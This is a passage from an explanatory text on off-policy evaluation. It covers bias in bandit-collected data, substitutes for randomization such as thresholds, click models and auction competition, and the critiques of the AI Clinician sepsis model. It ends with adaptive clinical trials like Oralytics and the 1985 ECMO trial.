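Some bandit algorithms don't randomise at all. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithms score each action by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average outcome so far, then take the action with the highest score. In a common version the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of requests so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the action. Suppose B has resolved 80 of 100 hard requests and A has resolved 12 of 20. B's score is 0.80 + 0.31 = 1.11 and A's is 0.60 + 0.69 = 1.29, so the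 next request goes to A. After about 18 more tries with a similar success rate, A's bonus has shrunk enough that B has the higher score.

The log will show both assistants handling similar requests and may look random. But given the history, the algorithm had only one possible choice at each step, so every propensity was 0 or 1. Inverse propensity weighting therefore can't use this log to evaluate a policy that would have chosen differently. *Thompson sampling*, another popular algorithm, randomises by choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. The operator can calculate and record these probabilities, but they can become extremely small for actions that have done badly.

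### Why the averages are too low

An analyst can compare average outcomes without using propensities if the algorithm chose its actions without regard to past results. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the averages are biased when past results influenced its choices.

Suppose the service tries each assistant once and then gives a third request to whichever did better, or to A if they tied. Let μ_A and μ_B be the true success rates. The expected errors in the two averages are

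A: −½ × μ_A × (1 − μ_A) × μ_B

B: −½ × μ_B × (1 − μ_B) × (1 − μ_A).

With success rates of 0.6 and 0.8, A's average is too low by 0.096 and B's by 0.032. This happens because an action gets more tries after good luck than after bad luck. If A fails on its first request and B succeeds, A isn't tried again and its average stays at 0. If A succeeds, it gets another request, which may bring its average down toward the true rate. Nie and colleagues show that greedy, ε-greedy and a leading UCB algorithm all tend to underestimate every action in this way. With ε-greedy, the bias practically disappears in long runs because every action keeps being tried. A purely greedy algorithm may abandon an action after a few unlucky results, so its bias can remain even after 1,000 rounds.

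Inverse propensity weighting removes the bias if the probabilities are known and above zero, but it can make the estimates very noisy. In small simulations with ε-greedy, Nie and colleagues found that its mean squared error was about 2.4 to 4 times that of the simple average. Their own correction estimates the true averages as the values that best explain both the outcomes and the algorithm's sequence of choices. It left between 1.6% and 18% of the original bias and reduced the mean squared error. However, the operator must add random noise to the algorithm's scores before each choice. With the type of noise they recommend, the choice probabilities have the softmax form, so even a UCB algorithm becomes random.

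Unbiased estimates can still have misleading margins of error. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of two equally good treatments. In the first half, each patient has an even chance of either treatment. In the second half, the treatment with the better average so far gets 90% of patients. If the first treatment is lucky early on, the average variance of its weighted outcomes is about 1.6 times that of a single outcome. If it is unlucky, the average variance is 6 times as large, because each later patient has only a 10% chance of getting it and those results are weighted by 10. Over many trials, this mixture of precise and imprecise estimates doesn't follow the usual bell curve, so ordinary confidence intervals aren't reliable.

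Hadad and colleagues correct this by combining weighting with a predictive model and giving less influence to periods when the treatment was rare. Under certain conditions on the treatment probabilities, the estimates follow a bell curve in large samples, even if some of those probabilities approach zero. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extends this kind of confidence interval to algorithms that use context, again on the assumption that exploration may shrink but never stops. If the algorithm abandons an action after a few tries, reweighting cannot make up for the missing data.

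Better estimates may also help the algorithm itself. *Online Multi-Armed Bandits with Adaptive Inference* points out that UCB and Thompson sampling rely on the same biased averages, and argues that correcting these averages can improve the algorithms' decisions.

### Low regret against precise estimates

These corrections make better use of the data but can't supply data that the algorithm didn't collect. In *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023) point out that minimizing regret makes it harder to estimate differences between actions, because some actions get too few observations. They derive a condition that identifies the designs in which neither regret nor precision can improve without worsening the other, and provide an adjustable algorithm that meets it.

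The formula at the start of this section gives a simple version of the trade-off. Over a million hard requests, an efficient bandit algorithm might try A 130 times, lose 26 successes and have a standard error of 0.043. If the operator guarantees A at least 1% of requests, the algorithm tries it about 10,000 times, loses 2,000 successes and has a standard error of 0.005. In both cases, the loss multiplied by the squared standard error is about 0.048.

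More informative feedback can ease the conflict. Xie, Cao and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, study systems that choose several items at once, such as a page of recommendations. Such a system can achieve a better combination of regret and precision if it records a result for each item instead of only a total, mainly because its estimates improve. The conflict also exists when people affect one another, as drivers and passengers do in ride-sharing. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024) proves a lower limit for this case by constructing two possible worlds in which no method can achieve both low regret and precise estimates.

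These results are consistent with the earlier example with success rates of 0.64 and 0.04, in which one log improved both precision and the success rate. There, the log was used to estimate the average result of a policy that mixes both actions, and most of the uncertainty came from the more successful one. The same log would give a poor estimate of the weaker action's success rate, because that action was taken only 20% of the time.

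An operator who wants both benefits can let a bandit algorithm handle most requests and set a minimum probability for every action that a future policy might reasonably use. The help service could start with a minimum of 5% for A on hard requests and lower it once the estimate is precise enough. It would have to raise the minimum again when a new version of A arrives, because the old results may no longer apply.

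## What can stand in for deliberate randomness

Some operators don't want to make choices at random, and others already have years of logs from systems that never did. Those logs still contain variation, because companies replace their rules from time to time, thresholds lead to different decisions in almost identical cases, and users click unpredictably. Researchers have used each of these sources of variation in place of a random draw, but each requires an assumption that a draw would have made unnecessary.

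### Taking turns

Suppose the help service sends odd-numbered requests to A and even-numbered ones to B without looking at them. Nothing about this is random. But if hard requests are no more likely to have odd numbers than even ones, each assistant still gets a fair sample of both kinds. To estimate the value of a new policy h, an analyst takes the records where h would have made the same choice and computes

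estimate = Σ r / T_a,

where r is the recorded outcome and T_a is the number of times the system took that record's action. Langford and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

Σ √( 2 ln(2kT / δ) / T_a ),

where the sum runs over the k actions and T is the number of records. For 20,000 requests split evenly between two assistants, the error is below about 0.11 with 95% confidence. This is a cautious limit, and the typical error would be well under 0.01. The system may even use past results to decide who gets the next request, as long as it ignores the request itself.

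However, taking turns loses as many successes as choosing at random at the same rate. Strict alternation sends half of the hard requests to A, as an even random split does, and sending every twentieth hard request to A matches sending one in twenty at random. The operator gains only predictability, and has to assume that requests don't arrive in a pattern that matches the turns.

Rotating whole policies is more practical. Langford and colleagues consider a company that has switched among several policies over time. Each policy may use the context, but the company must not use it to decide which policy to run. The analyst then treats the choice of policy as the action. If the help service ran its usual rule in odd weeks and sent everything to A in even weeks, the analyst could use the log to evaluate both policies and any combination of them, such as sending hard requests in Spanish to A and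 applying the usual rule to the rest. The analyst couldn't use it to evaluate a choice that neither policy would have made.

*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) extends this idea to logs where nobody recorded any probabilities. If one fixed rule ran on Monday and another on Tuesday, with equal traffic, the paper treats the two days as one policy that chose each rule with probability 0.5. The analyst estimates the probability of each action in each context from how often it occurred in that context over the whole log, and raises any estimate below a minimum τ to τ so that the weights don't become too large. On average, the result is the same as if a random policy had produced the log, provided that the world stayed the same throughout and that the rules did not learn from the data in the log.

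The first condition often fails. In an example from Strehl and colleagues, one ad appears only on the first day because its budget runs out, and another appears only on the second. An analyst who tests policies on the second day's records would give the second ad a probability of 1/2, although its true probability that day was 1. The estimate for the existing policy is then twice its true value, and the estimate for a policy that always picks the first ad is zero, even if that ad is better. The help service would have a similar problem if it switched hard requests from B to A in the month when the company launched a confusing product. Operators usually change a rule for a reason that may also affect the outcomes.

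Strehl and colleagues tested the method on about a month of records from an advertising company, with 880,000 ads and 19 million test events. With τ = 0.01, they estimated a click rate of 1.93% for a policy they had trained and 1.54% for random choices among the ads that had appeared on each page. With τ = 0.05, the estimates fell to 1.32% and 1.11%. The trained policy had the higher estimate both times, but raising τ, which the analyst chooses, lowered that estimate by almost a third. The company's own system had a click rate of 2.13%, so the test didn't show that the trained policy would be an improvement. Strehl and colleagues point out that the figures aren't directly comparable, partly because τ lowers the estimates.

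An earlier test by Langford and colleagues used 20 million records from Yahoo's advertising system, which violated their own condition because its choice of ads depended on the page. They estimated that sorting the chosen ads by past click rate would produce 8.6% more clicks than Yahoo's order, and that shuffling them would produce 1.6% more. It is surprising that a random order would beat the existing one, and they report no live test that could confirm or refute this.

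These two methods also leave out systems that both learn as they go and use the context, as many recommenders do. Langford and colleagues allow a policy that learns but ignores the context, while Strehl and colleagues allow fixed policies that use it. Strehl and colleagues say that no estimator works in general for systems that do both.

### Cases near a threshold

A single fixed rule can also produce useful comparisons. Suppose again that the help service scores each request's complexity from 0 to 1, and sends requests below 0.5 to A and the rest to B. A request that scores 0.49 is almost the same as one that scores 0.51, but they go to different assistants. If A resolves 80% of requests just below the threshold and B resolves 88% just above it, B is probably about 8 points better for requests of that complexity. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*. It assumes that each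 assistant's success rate changes gradually around the threshold, so a sudden jump there must come from the change of assistant.

The comparison fails if people can influence their scores. For example, customers might learn that writing "urgent" gets them the better assistant, and persistent customers would then gather just above the threshold. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) shows that if moving the threshold doesn't affect scores or potential outcomes, the jump in outcomes at the threshold measures the effect per additional person treated of moving the threshold slightly.

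Narita and colleagues extend the method to rules that use many variables and choose among several actions. For each case, a program generates random points in a small region around its context, applies the old rule to each point, and counts how often the rule picks each action. For a request that scores 0.49, the rule would pick A for 60% of the points between 0.44 and 0.54 and B for 40%. These shares serve as an *approximate propensity score*. The analyst compares actions using only the cases where at least two actions have shares above zero, and adjusts for the shares.

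This gives the difference between the actions at the boundary. To evaluate policies that make different choices elsewhere, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference is the same in every context. The value of a new policy is then the value of the old one plus, for each case that changes action, the estimated difference. The help service's current rule has a value of 0.85, since A resolves 90% of simple requests and B resolves 80% of hard ones. Sending everything to A would change half of the requests, at a loss of 8 points each:

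0.85 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.81.

If A resolves only 60% of hard requests, the true value is 0.75. The estimate is too high because A falls further behind B as requests get harder, which we can't detect from requests near the threshold.

Narita and colleagues applied the method to a coupon campaign at Mercari, an online marketplace. The company used a model to predict how much a coupon would affect each new customer's purchases. Its policy recommended coupons for the 80% with the highest predictions. In a simple comparison, customers with a recommendation spent less than the others by 17% of average spending. But near the cutoff, the recommendation raised spending by 35% to 92% of the average, depending on the size of the region used. The simple comparison was misleading because the policy tended to pick customers who were unlikely to buy.

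Mercari keeps 10% of each sale, so more coupons pay off only if each extra dollar of coupon points brings in more than $10 of purchases. The five estimates ranged from about $80 to $134. But only 2,758 to 9,602 of the 89,486 customers were close enough to the cutoff to be used in the estimates, and only two of the five estimates were significantly above $10 at the usual 95% level. Narita and colleagues acknowledge that without the assumption of a constant difference, the result supports only lowering the cutoff slightly. It provides little evidence on whether to give everyone a coupon.

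One simulation shows how valuable a few random choices are by comparison. Out of 50,000 records, 500 came from a random experiment and a fixed rule produced the rest. The 500 random records alone gave a typical error of 0.118. Adding cases near the boundaries reduced this only to between 0.112 and 0.115, even when the analysis used about 33,000 records and even though the simulation made the constant-difference assumption true, which favors the boundary method. In a second simulation with no random records, the boundary method's typical error was under 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a predictive model of the wrong form.

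Several methods are meant to estimate effects further from the threshold. *Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Design Using Comonotonicity* (2025) estimates the results of other cutoffs by assuming that the average outcomes with and without treatment rise and fall together. In the help service, this would mean that requests harder for B are also harder for A. *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) gives a range instead of a single number. To apply that range to a new cutoff, the analyst must also assume that moving the cutoff doesn't change how people respond to treatment. These methods seem to be little used so far. *Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity* (2025) counted only four studies that cite recent proposals of this kind.

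### Users' own clicks

A shop that always shows the same products in the same order makes no random choices, but its customers don't always click on the same product. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* uses this variation. The outcome of interest is what happens after a click, such as a purchase. Instead of weighting each ranking by the probability that a policy would show it, the method weights each clicked item by

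probability of a click on the item under the new policy / probability of a click on it under the old policy.

In the paper's three-item toy example, the old policy always shows the same order, while the new one often puts the third item higher.

| Item | Click probability, old policy | Click probability, new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
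| Third | 0.20 | 0.48 | 2.40 |

Ordinary weighting could use only one of the six possible orders here, but every item now has a usable weight. Suppose the third item gets 200 clicks and $1,000 in sales over 1,000 visits. The new policy should get about 480 clicks and $2,400 in sales from that item.

The estimate is unbiased under two conditions. First, any item that users might click under the new policy must have had some chance of a click under the old one, which rules out products the shop never displayed. Second, the average value of a click must depend only on the user and the item, not on the rest of the ranking. This fails if, for example, people who click on the third item have already rejected the first two and are more serious about buying. Moving the item to the top would then attract less serious buyers, whose clicks would be worth less than $5 on average.

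The method also needs the click probabilities, including those for rankings that the old policy never showed. In the toy example, the log contains the third item only in third place, so the figure of 0.48 can't come from the log. In practice, a model estimates it from other users who saw the item in a higher position, and the estimate may be wrong if those users have different tastes. The paper shows that the bias depends on errors in the ratio of the two click probabilities, so an error that changes both by the same proportion adds no bias. But if the model underestimates how much a higher position helps, the errors won't cancel. If the shop only wants to predict clicks, every click has a value of 1, and the estimate is essentially the click model's prediction.

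The researchers tested the method on simulated logs of 500 to 4,000 records. It had much less bias than ordinary weighting and remained the most accurate method when they made the value of a click depend on the other items. They also measured how often each method's estimates correctly favored a new policy that was better than the old one. When the logs came from a fully fixed policy, ordinary weighting's estimates never did, because it assigns zero value to every ranking missing from the logs. However, every ranking in these simulations showed all six available items, so the first condition always held.

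A harder test used data from the video app Kuaishou, with ten items and six places. Some items that the new policy would show were missing from the old rankings, and the new method had a noticeable bias, though a smaller one than its rivals had. The records of how much users watched were real, but the researchers simulated the clicks. Since the method relies on clicks to replace the random draw, its central element has not yet been tested on real behavior.

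### Competition in ad auctions

In many online ad auctions, the system gives each ad a score, often the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, and shows the ad with the highest score. With the same ads and scores, the same ad always wins. When a company uses logs from such an auction to evaluate a new fixed scoring model, each logged result gets a weight of 1 if the new model would have shown the same ad and 0 if it wouldn't. The plain weighted estimate for the new model can therefore never be higher than the old model's result.

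Yeom, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Determinism*, look for randomness in the competition instead. An ad wins if its score is higher than the best score among its rivals, which they call the *market price*. Different rivals turn up in each auction, so the market price varies. The researchers divide the possible scores into ranges and use the log to estimate how often the market price falls into each one. The approximate propensity for an ad whose score is in a given range is

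probability that the market price is in that range / probability that it is in that range or a higher one.

Suppose the market price falls into four ranges, from lowest to highest, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An ad in the second range has an approximate propensity of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and an ad in the third has 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67. If the new model moves an ad from the second range to the third, its recorded outcome gets a weight of 0.67 / 0.5 = 1.33. The method then uses the self-normalized estimator and caps the largest 1% of weights.

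The approximate propensity differs from the ad's chance of winning. With the same four ranges, an ad at the bottom of the third range would win 70% of the time. The approximate propensity can even fall as the score rises. If the first two probabilities were 0.4 and 0.1, it would drop from 0.4 to 0.17. The proof that weighting gives the right average therefore doesn't apply, and the case for the method depends on how well it works.

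It also depends on the competition being unrelated to the outcome. For example, a search for car insurance may attract both high bids and users who are ready to click, so the audience would change along with the market price. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out features of the user and the ad, and that errors in the estimated market price can bias the result.

They first tested the method on AuctionNet, a simulated advertising market, with one bidding strategy as the logging policy and six others as targets. All six targets had a higher click rate than the logging policy, by about 35% to 42%. The method correctly predicted an improvement for each, but so would a method that always predicted one. The size of the errors is more informative. The typical error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 25.6 for a version that fits standard curves to the market price. Much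 of this accuracy came from capping the weights, since the error was 20.4 points without the cap. The method failed to rank the six strategies, with a correlation of −0.11 between estimated and true improvements, although some of the true differences were too small to matter.

The researchers compared their estimates with a two-week A/B test of two click-prediction models at the Korean internet company NAVER. The method predicted the direction of the difference correctly 92.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the version with standard curves. For daily predictions, these figures equal 13 and 11 of 14 days. The average error size was nearly the same for both. This is encouraging, but a two-day difference in one test of one pair of models is weak evidence. Criteo's comparison covered 39 A/B tests.

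NAVER now uses the method to decide which models to A/B test. In one case, the company dropped a model because its estimate was low. This avoided a test, but nobody will find out whether the estimate was right. If NAVER tested a random few of the rejected models, it could measure how often the method rejects good ones.

### Smoothness bounds

Most of the methods so far give a single number, but the smoothness bounds of Khan and colleagues give a range. They rely on a limit, L, on how fast the average outcome can change with the context. For a case without support, each supported case gives a lower bound equal to its predicted outcome minus L times the distance between the two cases, and an upper bound equal to its predicted outcome plus the same amount. The range runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound. For the help service, setting L to 4 points per 0.1 of complexity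 gave a range of 0.80 to 0.90.

The data can show that L is too small but never that it is large enough. Khan and colleagues demonstrated this on a public dataset of yeast proteins, using a simulated policy that guessed each protein's class and never made guesses it considered unlikely. With 10,000 records, the data contradicted L = 2 in about 89% of trials. With 4,000 records, they never did, so an analyst with the smaller log could not have learned from it that 2 was too small. Values of 3 and above were consistent with the data in every trial, but they allow such rapid changes that the resulting range may be barely narrower than the worst-case range. At L = 5, the outcome for one protein places no limit on the outcome for another that differs from it by 0.2 on a single measurement, where the full scale is 1.

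Khan and colleagues therefore advise operators to ask how large L could be before the decision would change, rather than choosing L in advance. Suppose the help service would accept the cheap assistant for everything if the overall success rate stayed at 0.75 or more. The rate is guaranteed to stay that high as long as A's success rate drops by no more than 8 points per 0.1 of complexity. The steepest drop in the log is 4 points per 0.1, so managers can debate whether A might deteriorate twice as fast on requests it has never handled. That question is easier to discuss than whether a predictive model extrapolates correctly, but managers still can't answer it from the log.

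Other assumptions can narrow the range further. If A never does better on a harder request than on an easier one, it can resolve at most 80% of hard requests, which lowers the upper end of the range from 0.90 to 0.85. The method works less well with many variables, because most cases are then far apart, and with categories such as language, which may have no meaningful neighboring values.

Bounds like these are most useful when a log already contains some randomness. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) studied how conferences match papers with reviewers. Some conferences randomize assignments, limiting the probability of any particular match, to stop dishonest reviewers from arranging to get their friends' papers. The researchers used this randomness to evaluate other ways of assigning reviewers. They applied weighting to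 matches that could have happened under the conference's policy, and smoothness or monotonicity bounds to those that could not.

The data came from a workshop with 95 papers and from AAAI 2022, a large AI conference with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. Giving more weight to the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's own publications improved review quality, as measured by the expertise and confidence that reviewers reported for themselves. The randomness itself reduced this measure only slightly. These self-reports may differ from the quality of what the reviewers wrote.

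### What each method can answer

The methods are hard to rank because they answer different questions.

| Source of variation | What it can answer | What replaces the random draw | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns or rotated policies | The value of any policy built from choices that the system made in its turns | Conditions stay the same, and the turns are unrelated to the cases | The value of choices that no past policy made |
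| Cases near a threshold | The effect of moving the threshold slightly | Outcomes change gradually there, and nobody manipulates the score | The effect of large changes, unless the difference is the same everywhere |
| Users' clicks | The value of showing the same items in a different order | Accurate click probabilities, and a click's value that doesn't depend on the ranking | The value of items that users never saw |
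| Competition in auctions | Whether a new scoring model is likely to beat the old one | Rival scores that are unrelated to users' interest | The value of ads that never won |
| Smoothness | A range for the value of any policy | A limit on how fast outcomes change | Where in the range the value lies, or whether the limit is right |

Most of the methods in the table can't answer management's question about A. The threshold method covers only requests with scores near 0.5, and the methods for clicks and auctions don't apply. Assuming smoothness gives a range that depends on L. Rotation would work if the service had ever sent hard requests to A, but it never did.

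The service can take a small random sample where these assumptions are most likely to fail. Suppose it randomly selects 100 requests with complexity scores between 0.9 and 1.0 and sends them to A. If B's success rate falls steadily from 88% at the threshold to 72% at the top of the scale, A should resolve about 66% of them under the constant-difference assumption, and at least 62% under the smoothness assumption with L at 4 points per 0.1. If A resolves only 44, with a margin of error of about 10 points, both assumptions are wrong. About 30 fewer requests would have been resolved than if B had handled them all.

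## Randomised treatment choices in medicine

A wrong dose in intensive care can kill a patient, whereas a customer whose hard request goes to the wrong assistant in the help service only has to write in again. Researchers who want to evaluate a new treatment policy therefore often start from records of ordinary care, in which doctors chose every treatment and nobody recorded how likely each choice was.

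### A treatment policy for sepsis

In sepsis, a severe reaction to infection damages the organs. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the AI Clinician, software that recommends doses of both, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it from 17,083 admissions to the intensive care units of one American teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

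The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states according to the patient's measurements. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, which gave 25 possible actions in every block. The software used the records to estimate what happened to patients in each state after each action, then calculated which actions gave the best chance of survival, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100.

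The team evaluated this policy with weighted importance sampling, which is another name for the self-normalized estimator. They had to estimate the propensities from the doctors' past choices. In the second group of hospitals, the estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. Each life saved adds 200 points, so the difference of 27.6 is equivalent to about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Only about 16 in 100 patients had died in those hospitals, so if the estimate were right, the policy would have prevented most of the deaths, which would be extraordinary for a change in the doses of two familiar treatments.

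### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Earlier that year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had shown how fragile such estimates can be in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. The team built a policy of the same kind from the same teaching hospital's records and tested it on 3,855 patients it hadn't learned from. The policy recommended only one action in each state, so a patient's history had a nonzero weight only if the doctors had given the recommended doses in every block. On average, only 25 patients met this condition.

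The number is so small because the weights multiply over a long sequence. An average stay lasted 13 blocks, and if doctors gave the recommended doses two times out of three, only about one patient in 200 would receive them in all 13. The patients whose treatment did match had mostly short stays, averaging about 15 hours compared with 52 hours for all patients. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients counted.

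One of the estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the other policies. That estimate used only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. The help service's fixed log led to the same kind of mistake. The self-normalized estimator gave A a 90% success rate because only simple requests had reached A.

A larger database would contain more matching patients, but it wouldn't remove confounding. Doctors may respond to things at the bedside that the record omits, and Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can show that a record contains every confounder. They also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the policies recommended options for which there was almost no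 data. The recommendations also depended on arbitrary technical choices. When the researchers sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

The AI Clinician's developers also reported, as simpler evidence, that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. But Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy of never treating anyone and for one of choosing doses at random. This happens because sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most of the dose levels are tiny compared with the largest, so nearly any policy appears to agree best with the care of patients who needed little treatment.

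In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed the same anomaly in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the developers' 500 models, the never-treat policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. Jeter and colleagues argued that the method doesn't evaluate the software on hard cases. If a patient dies despite good care and the software would have treated them differently, the death lowers the doctors' score but has almost no effect on the software's. They also built their own version using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. It recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was dangerously low for much of a 15-hour period.

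The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected, fairly, that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a small part of the data, and that one patient proves nothing. They also explained that the estimate for the never-treat policy uses only the healthiest patients, and said the AI Clinician couldn't have the same problem because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This difference between the policies doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations were typical.

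As further reassurance, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is evidence that the data cover single recommended actions, but not that they cover whole stays in which doctors followed every recommendation. The developers agreed with their critics that the software was not ready for patients and needed prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients during their treatment.

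Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within one four-hour block, so the record seems to show a drug given to someone with normal blood pressure. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested the effect of fixed time blocks in a diabetes simulator and a simple navigation task. Policies learned from such data did much worse when run live, and standard off-policy evaluation could fail to detect this.

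### What randomized trials found

Imperial College London, the developers' university, announced plans to test the AI Clinician in British hospitals in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. The steps since then have been small. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which doctors saw the software's advice on 24 recorded patient scenarios. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, a later study at two London hospitals was designed to ask doctors in real time whether a suggested dose was appropriate, too high or too low. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists it as an observational study with 64 planned participants and unknown status, last updated in February 2023. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, still states that such systems need prospective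 evaluation before deployment.

A large randomized trial has tested the AI Clinician's general advice to give less fluid and more vasopressors. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, either to restricted fluids with early vasopressors or to more fluids with later vasopressors. Over the first 24 hours, the first group received about 1.1 liters less fluid. The median patient in each group spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of the hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups was plus or minus 2.7 days. The trial didn't test the AI Clinician itself, and adjusting doses to each patient could help even if making the same change for everyone does not. But the result makes it harder to believe that shifting from fluids toward vasopressors could prevent most deaths.

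In a second, similar case, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a model on records of 14,453 patients to learn when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. According to Lesnick's summary, the model recommended the drug for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. Care that agreed with the model was associated with about 19% lower odds of dying in the hospital. *Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported a randomized trial in which earlier vasopressin reduced neither deaths nor other bad outcomes. Here too, the model's rule for choosing patients may be better than starting earlier for everyone, but only a trial that assigns patients to the rule can show this.

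Researchers still publish estimates of this type, including one for VentPilot, a system from October 2026 that recommends ventilator settings. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations had 3.1 to 5.0 more ventilator-free days, but as Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out, nobody had assigned those patients to VentPilot's guidance. The objection to the AI Clinician's mortality figures also applies here, because patients who are easy to treat may be more likely to receive care that matches the recommendations.

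Hospitals can use their existing software to run trials that have not yet been done. Veeva's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, with a planned 300 patients, in which the computer randomly chooses whether to prompt a doctor to start vasopressin early or late.

### Prompts that an app randomizes many times

Randomization is easier to accept when each choice can do little harm, as with the reminders that health apps send. In a *micro-randomized trial*, each time the app could send a reminder, perhaps hundreds of times per person, it decides at random whether to do so and records the probability of sending one. Analysts then compare what people did shortly after a reminder with what they did when the app could have sent one but didn't. HeartSteps, a well-known early example, randomized suggestions to be more active.

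A more recent example is Oralytics, an app that sends messages encouraging people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. An electric toothbrush with sensors measures their brushing. Before the trial, the designers had data on 32 people from an earlier study, but *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) notes that the study had sent no messages. The designers could use the data to learn how people brush without messages, but not how messages would change their brushing.

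Oralytics first ran as a pilot with 10 people, described in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), each person took part for 70 days, and twice a day, an hour before they usually brushed their teeth, an algorithm decided whether to send them a prompt. The algorithm made about 11,000 decisions in total and updated its policy every week, so the chance of a prompt could depend on what it had learned.

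If such an app sends more prompts on evenings when someone is likely to brush only briefly, simply comparing evenings with and without prompts can make helpful prompts look harmful. The kidney-stone comparison has the same confounding, and analysts can correct for it by weighting the data using the recorded probabilities.

Designers can protect this analysis by limiting the probabilities, like the minimum share of hard requests for A in the help service. If every probability stays between 0.2 and 0.8, no weight can exceed 5. Across 11,000 decisions, the app would send a prompt at least about 2,200 times and withhold one at least as often.

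A designer can choose the limits by comparing how much precision each one loses. If the app sends a prompt with probability p, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1 / (p × (1 − p)). Compared with an even split, a probability of 0.8 requires about 1.6 times as many decisions for the same precision, 0.95 about 5.3 times as many, and 0.99 about 25 times as many. A limit of 0.8 therefore lets the algorithm use most of what it learns with a moderate loss of precision, while a limit of 0.99 leaves very little information for later evaluation.

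These trials measure the immediate effects of single prompts. They are less suited to finding out whether people who get prompts for years have healthier teeth, or whether frequent prompts lead them to ignore the app. Everyone in the Oralytics trial used the app, so there was no comparison group without it. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore announced a second phase with a randomized control group, planned for spring 2025.

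### The trial with one conventional patient

Trials can also change the probability of assigning each treatment as results come in, so that fewer patients get the treatment that is doing worse. This method, *response-adaptive randomization*, is closely related to bandit algorithms. A 1985 trial in Michigan used it to test ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) on critically ill newborns. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

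The trial followed a rule called *randomized play-the-winner*, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. For each baby, the doctors draw a ball, give the treatment it names and put it back. If the baby survives, they add another ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other treatment. The first baby got ECMO and survived, which raised the chance of ECMO to 2/3. The second got conventional treatment and died, which raised the chance of ECMO to 3/4. The next ten babies all got ECMO and survived, as *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) recounts. For the last baby, the chance of ECMO was 12/13, or 92%.

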